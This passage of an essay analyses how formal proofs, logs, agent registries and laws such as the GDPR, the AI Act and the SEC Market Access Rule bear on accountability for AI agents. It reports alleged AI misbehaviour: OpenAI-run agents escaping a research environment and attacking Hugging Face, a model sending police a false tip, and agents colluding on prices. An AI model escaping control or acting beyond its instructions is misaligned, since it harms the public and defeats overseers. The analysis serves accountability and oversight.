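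Supporters of formal methods expect proofs to support accountability as well as compliance, since a stored proof helps people trace an error. Sceptics expect companies to blame the software, or to treat the proof as a reason not to investigate further. Whether proofs make anyone answerable depends partly on what courts and regulators require.

### What technical evidence can give a court

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code would not make automated decisions accountable, contrary to a common view. Most people cannot read code, and even experts often cannot predict from it what a program will do. Published code also does not show that an official used it in a particular case. Some secrecy is legitimate too. For example, a tax authority that published its rules for choosing whom to audit would help people avoid audits.

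The 2017 paper "Accountable Algorithms" proposed that organisations prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they applied the same rules, fixed in advance, to everyone. An organisation would publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule before it knew whose cases the rule would decide. After each decision, a zero-knowledge proof would show that the committed rule gives that result for that person's data. The organisation could then keep the rule secret but could not invent a special one for an applicant it disliked.

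Decisions that involve chance need extra safeguards. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, nobody can show that an official who reports tails is lying, or rule out that the official kept flipping until tails came up. The camping shop could do the same with a language model by asking it twenty times whether sleeping bags are similar to tents and keeping the only "yes". Kroll and colleagues therefore want random inputs to be outside the control of anyone with an interest in the result. The Airlock addresses the same problem by keeping an expert's first answer.

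Procedural regularity does not make a rule lawful. A shop that defined "similar" by catalogue category could apply its definition perfectly and still be wrong about every customer. Legislators often leave such words vague on purpose, because they cannot agree on the details or want to see what works. Courts settle the meaning when a dispute arises. Programmers will therefore never receive a complete specification, so Kroll and colleagues advise building systems that are "reviewable, not just compliant".

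The shop would therefore need to store what each customer bought and what each email offered, as well as the fact that *Similar* was true. If a court rejected the shop's definition, the shop could apply the court's version to the stored facts and find out who had received an unlawful email. A log of proofs and verdicts alone would show only that the shop had followed its own definition.

Critics soon replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. They wanted outsiders to keep auditing the results. Kroll and colleagues had doubted that audits were enough, partly because comparing a program's inputs and outputs reveals little about why it treats people differently. They also pointed to a 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters'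 test because of their racial impact. An organisation that waits for an audit may therefore find that correcting the results is itself unlawful. Audits can still expose problems that nobody thought to address in the specification, so verification and auditing work better together.

### What the GDPR requires the shop to show

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must follow the regulation's principles and "be able to demonstrate" that it does. The regulation's term for this duty is "accountability". Under Article 7, an organisation relying on consent must also be able to show that the person consented.

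A machine-checked proof that every email followed the consent rule would help with the general duty, as evidence that the shop applied its rule consistently. The proof would be irrelevant if Ana denied having consented, because it assumes that she did. A copy of the form she saw and a record of her clicking the confirmation link would be much better evidence of her consent.

Even for the general duty, a proof would probably not be enough. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove its security measures were appropriate, and that an expert's report is not always necessary or sufficient to do so. A court would probably take a similar view of a formal proof and look at how the whole system worked in practice.

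The GDPR also makes it hard for an organisation to blame its software. Under Article 82, an organisation that has broken the regulation avoids paying compensation only if it proves that it is not "in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The shop would struggle to prove this because it chose the checker, approved the formula and kept the records.

### Logs and human oversight

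The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that promotes sleeping bags is very unlikely to be high-risk, but an agent that assesses whether people qualify for loans usually is. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

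The developer of a high-risk system must design it to record events automatically, and a company that uses the system must normally keep the logs for at least six months. A trace detailed enough for a runtime monitor would meet much of this duty. However, the logs must also help people identify risks, so a lender would have to record more than whether each action passed its checks.

The Act also requires that human overseers be able to interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system. A proof of compliance is no substitute for this oversight. Suppose a lender's policy treats a freelancer's irregular income as no income. A proof that the agent applied the policy correctly would not help an employee notice the problem. It might make the employee less likely to look, because "formally verified" sounds like a reason to stop checking. The Act requires designers to help overseers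 stay aware that they may rely too much on a machine's output.

### When an agent causes damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not for an unwanted email.

Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies people's computers, and the agent deletes a family's only copies of their holiday photos. The company has a proof that the agent deletes only files marked as duplicates. The family would normally have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. Three rules make this easier:

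- If the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
- If the agent's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may only have to show that a defect is likely.

The company can try to rebut these presumptions. A stored trace and proof would help it disclose evidence, and could defeat a claim that the agent deleted unmarked files. But they would not settle whether the agent was defective, because the legal test is the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the program that marks duplicates confuses two similar photos, the proof is still valid, but the product may be defective. The court can also require the company to present its evidence in an easily understood form, so thousands of lines of Lean would not be enough.

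### Rules for brokers

A proof comes closest to what the law requires under the US Market Access Rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5). The rule does not require a proof, but a proof that the software blocks every order above the broker's preset limits would be strong evidence that this control works.

The rest of the rule depends much more on people. A broker must choose appropriate limits, document its controls and regularly review whether they work. Each year its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Proving each trade compliant therefore covers only part of the rule, though the Lean-Agent Protocol claims to satisfy it this way. A proof could make a chief executive more confident about signing the certification, but the signature identifies a person who must answer if the controls fail.

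FINRA, which supervises US brokers, published guidance on AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. According to Rhodes and Kang, this was the first annual report to discuss supervision, record-keeping, testing and monitoring for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. They match parts of their signed execution record to existing rules. Signed permissions for each action would support the rules on supervising a firm's activities and testing that supervision. Linked hashes would support the rules on keeping accurate business records, and replay would let an auditor reconstruct what an agent did.

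Rhodes and Kang add that their system "does not replace supervision". FINRA's rules require firms to assign supervision to qualified people, and the record only gives those people something to examine. The hashes also meet only part of a firm's record-keeping needs, because they can reveal that someone changed an entry but cannot restore the original, which a broker must be able to produce.

### Naming who answers for each assumption

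All these rules reach conditions that a proof takes for granted. Ciliberto and colleagues propose to deal with such conditions in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. They label each condition according to how the parties handle it. For the camping shop's marketing, part of an assurance case might look like this:

| Condition | Label | What supports it | Who answers for it |
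|---|---|---|---|
| The software checks the objection list before each email | Proof | A machine-checked proof about the code | The software supplier |
| The mail service keeps every unsubscribe request until someone reads it | Assigned responsibility | A contract term and the service's test results | The mail provider |
| Employees enter telephone objections within a day | Mitigation | Weekly checks on a sample of calls | The shop's manager |
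| A court would agree with the shop's reading of "similar" | Accepted risk | A lawyer's written opinion | The shop |

A condition can have more than one label. The shop could hold the mail provider responsible for keeping requests and also send test messages to check that it does. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to agree in advance on what will happen if a condition fails. They also warn that a promise to answer for a failure is not evidence that the condition holds.

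Some remedies could be automatic. A program could compare an agent's payment instructions with the provider's statements and refund any overcharge from money held in reserve. The program could make mistakes, so it would need the same analysis as any other tool. An automatic remedy also works only if the failure appears in the records, so it would not help Ana if nobody recorded her phone call.

This may be the most useful part of the proposal for accountability, because it names someone responsible for each weak point before anything goes wrong. But an assurance case allocates responsibility only among the parties that agree to it. The shop may accept the risk that a court will read "similar" differently, but Ana, who receives the unlawful email, never accepted that risk. If the mail provider loses her request, the shop may be able to recover its costs from the provider, but it still has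 to answer to her. Similarly, under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to people its product harms.

### A register of agents

An assurance case is little help to someone who does not know whose agent harmed them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this part of a "legal attribution gap". Existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customers authorised.

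In the proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a company would register each agent with an independent registry, which would link the agent to an identified person or company. The company would attach contracts or policies to the agent's entry, each containing both ordinary legal text and clauses that a computer can evaluate.

A separate program called the legal interlock would check every action that these documents govern. It would first confirm that the running agent is the registered one, then reach one of four verdicts:

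- **Allow:** the action goes ahead.
- **Deny:** the action does not run.
- **Escalate:** the responsible person decides.
- **Forward:** the system that holds the agent's current legal status decides.

For each action, the interlock would record the agent's identity, the clause and its version, the verdict, the time and a hash of the data. If a clause used a word such as "similar", a designated AI model could judge whether the word applied, and the system would record the model's output. Machine learning could make a verdict stricter but never change "deny" to "allow".

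Suppose the shop's agent creates a helper that translates one email and disappears after thirty seconds. The helper would have its own entry in the registry, beneath the agent's, and could not have more authority than the agent. Its record would remain after it disappeared. Horton and seL4's badges can show which party or program made a call, and AULA would also connect that call to someone with legal duties.

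When agents from two companies deal with each other, each company's interlock would sign a statement of the terms it applied and the verdict it reached. Software would compare the statements, usually after the action, and record any mismatch against both companies. For large payments and other serious actions, the companies could require several interlocks to agree beforehand.

AULA addresses who is answerable more fully than proof-carrying contracts do, but its guarantees are weaker. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their clauses hold under stated assumptions. Blycha and colleagues describe some failures as "prevented by construction" but acknowledge that these design claims still need a formal specification and proof. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to test whether AULA reduces harm, but have not yet published the results.

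If Anthropic had registered the model that sent the false tip in Philadelphia and routed its browser's requests through an interlock, there would have been a record of the tip on 18 July, but somebody at Anthropic would still have had to read it. The police would have learned nothing from the anonymous form because, as Blycha and colleagues recognise, an undeclared agent can use a website made for people. The public part of the registry would not contain names either, although the registrar could disclose them where the law provides for it.

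The gap is also narrower when people know which company is involved. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That year, a US court let a job applicant pursue a claim that the supplier of an AI screening tool had acted as the employers' agent. Neither case needed a registry, which would help most when nobody knows whose agent acted or when several companies' agents contributed to the harm.

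AULA also leaves harm to people outside its contracts to the ordinary law of negligence and similar rules. According to the paper, the most significant legal question it leaves open is how a court would combine those rules with the companies' own division of responsibility. AULA would not ensure that people review escalated requests before approving them, either. If a manager approved one without reading it, the record would identify the manager, but the approval would not have prevented any harm.

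### Legal credit for verified agents

Some supporters of formal methods want the law to reward verification. Rizaldi and Althoff propose a strong version of this, in which automated vehicles that provably obeyed the traffic rules would be cleared of blame.

A reward could be worthwhile because ordinary liability often gives companies too little reason to prevent small harms. Few people would sue over one email. Suppose a shop sends $n$ emails in a campaign and expects to pay $L$ for each unlawful one. If the unlawful share is $p$ without a checker and $q$ with one, the checker saves the shop $n(p-q)L$. If verification made the shop immune from all liability, the saving would rise to $npL$.

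For example, a shop might send a campaign of 10,000 emails, of which 2% would be unlawful without a checker and 0.5% with a good one. The shop expects to pay €10 for each unlawful email, half in fines and half in compensation. The checker costs €1,700 per campaign but saves only €1,500, so the shop does not buy it. If using the checker gave the shop full immunity, it would save €2,000. The checker would then be worth buying, and the number of unlawful emails would fall from 200 to 50.

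Full immunity would also protect a shop that used a €200 checker with a rule too weak to stop anything. The shop would be €1,800 better off with this useless checker, compared with €300 with the good one. The 200 people who received unlawful emails would get no compensation.

Companies have designed software to pass a check before. Kroll and colleagues note that Volkswagen programmed its engines to defeat emissions tests. A weak specification can also be an honest mistake. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could book a useless trip and still prove that it had met every clause.

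Reliable commitments can also endanger outsiders. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that they can support harmful coordination and make threats more credible. Two camping shops, for example, could have their agents prove to each other that they would never sell a tent below an agreed price. The proofs would make the price-fixing more effective, since neither shop could secretly undercut the other. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock runs certain kinds of contract.

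A regulator could avoid some of these problems by giving credit only for specifications that a government agency has helped develop and approved. Kroll and colleagues suggest that agencies work with developers to identify the properties a program should have, so that developers can build it to satisfy them and prove that it does. They do not want developers to fill gaps in the law themselves, because developers rarely have expertise in the policy, do not answer to voters, and make choices that affect everyone the program deals with. They also suggest expiry dates for software that applies the law, to force people to review it.

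The credit could also apply to fines but not to compensation. In the marketing example, a good checker with an approved specification would save the shop €1,000 in fines and €750 in compensation. That is €50 more than the checker costs, so the shop would still buy it. The 50 people who received unlawful emails could still claim compensation.

EU law already gives partial credit of this kind. Under the GDPR, an approved certification can help an organisation demonstrate compliance, and regulators take it into account when they decide on fines, but it does not reduce the organisation's responsibility. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows official EU standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. A formal specification could become part of such a standard and so receive public review, though at the pace of standards bodies.

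### California's case against OpenAI

A California lawsuit shows how much a court may have to consider beyond whether an agent followed its rules. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a research environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days.

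The state relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, used a flawed testing environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. The state's claims are still allegations, and the case is at an early stage.

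The court would have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate given what it knew. A proof that the testing environment met its specification could be relevant, but the state could reply that the specification overlooked a known way out. The proof would also not explain why nobody noticed the earlier warning signs. A complete, tamper-evident record would help the court decide, whichever side the decision favoured. Companies may not want to keep such a record, which is a reason for the law to require one.

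Public claims about verification could create legal risks. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. A firm could face a similar accusation if it advertised its agents as provably lawful when it had proved only that they followed its own formal version of the law.

Verification may eventually affect such cases even if legislators never give it formal credit. Blycha and colleagues argue that when the law requires every reasonably practicable precaution, companies tend to have a duty to use a tool once it is effective and affordable. They also point out that in negligence law, usually only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens. Now that several incidents have been published, a company could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect an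 agent to exceed its instructions. If proof-based controls became cheap and reliable, a court could ask why a company had not used them.
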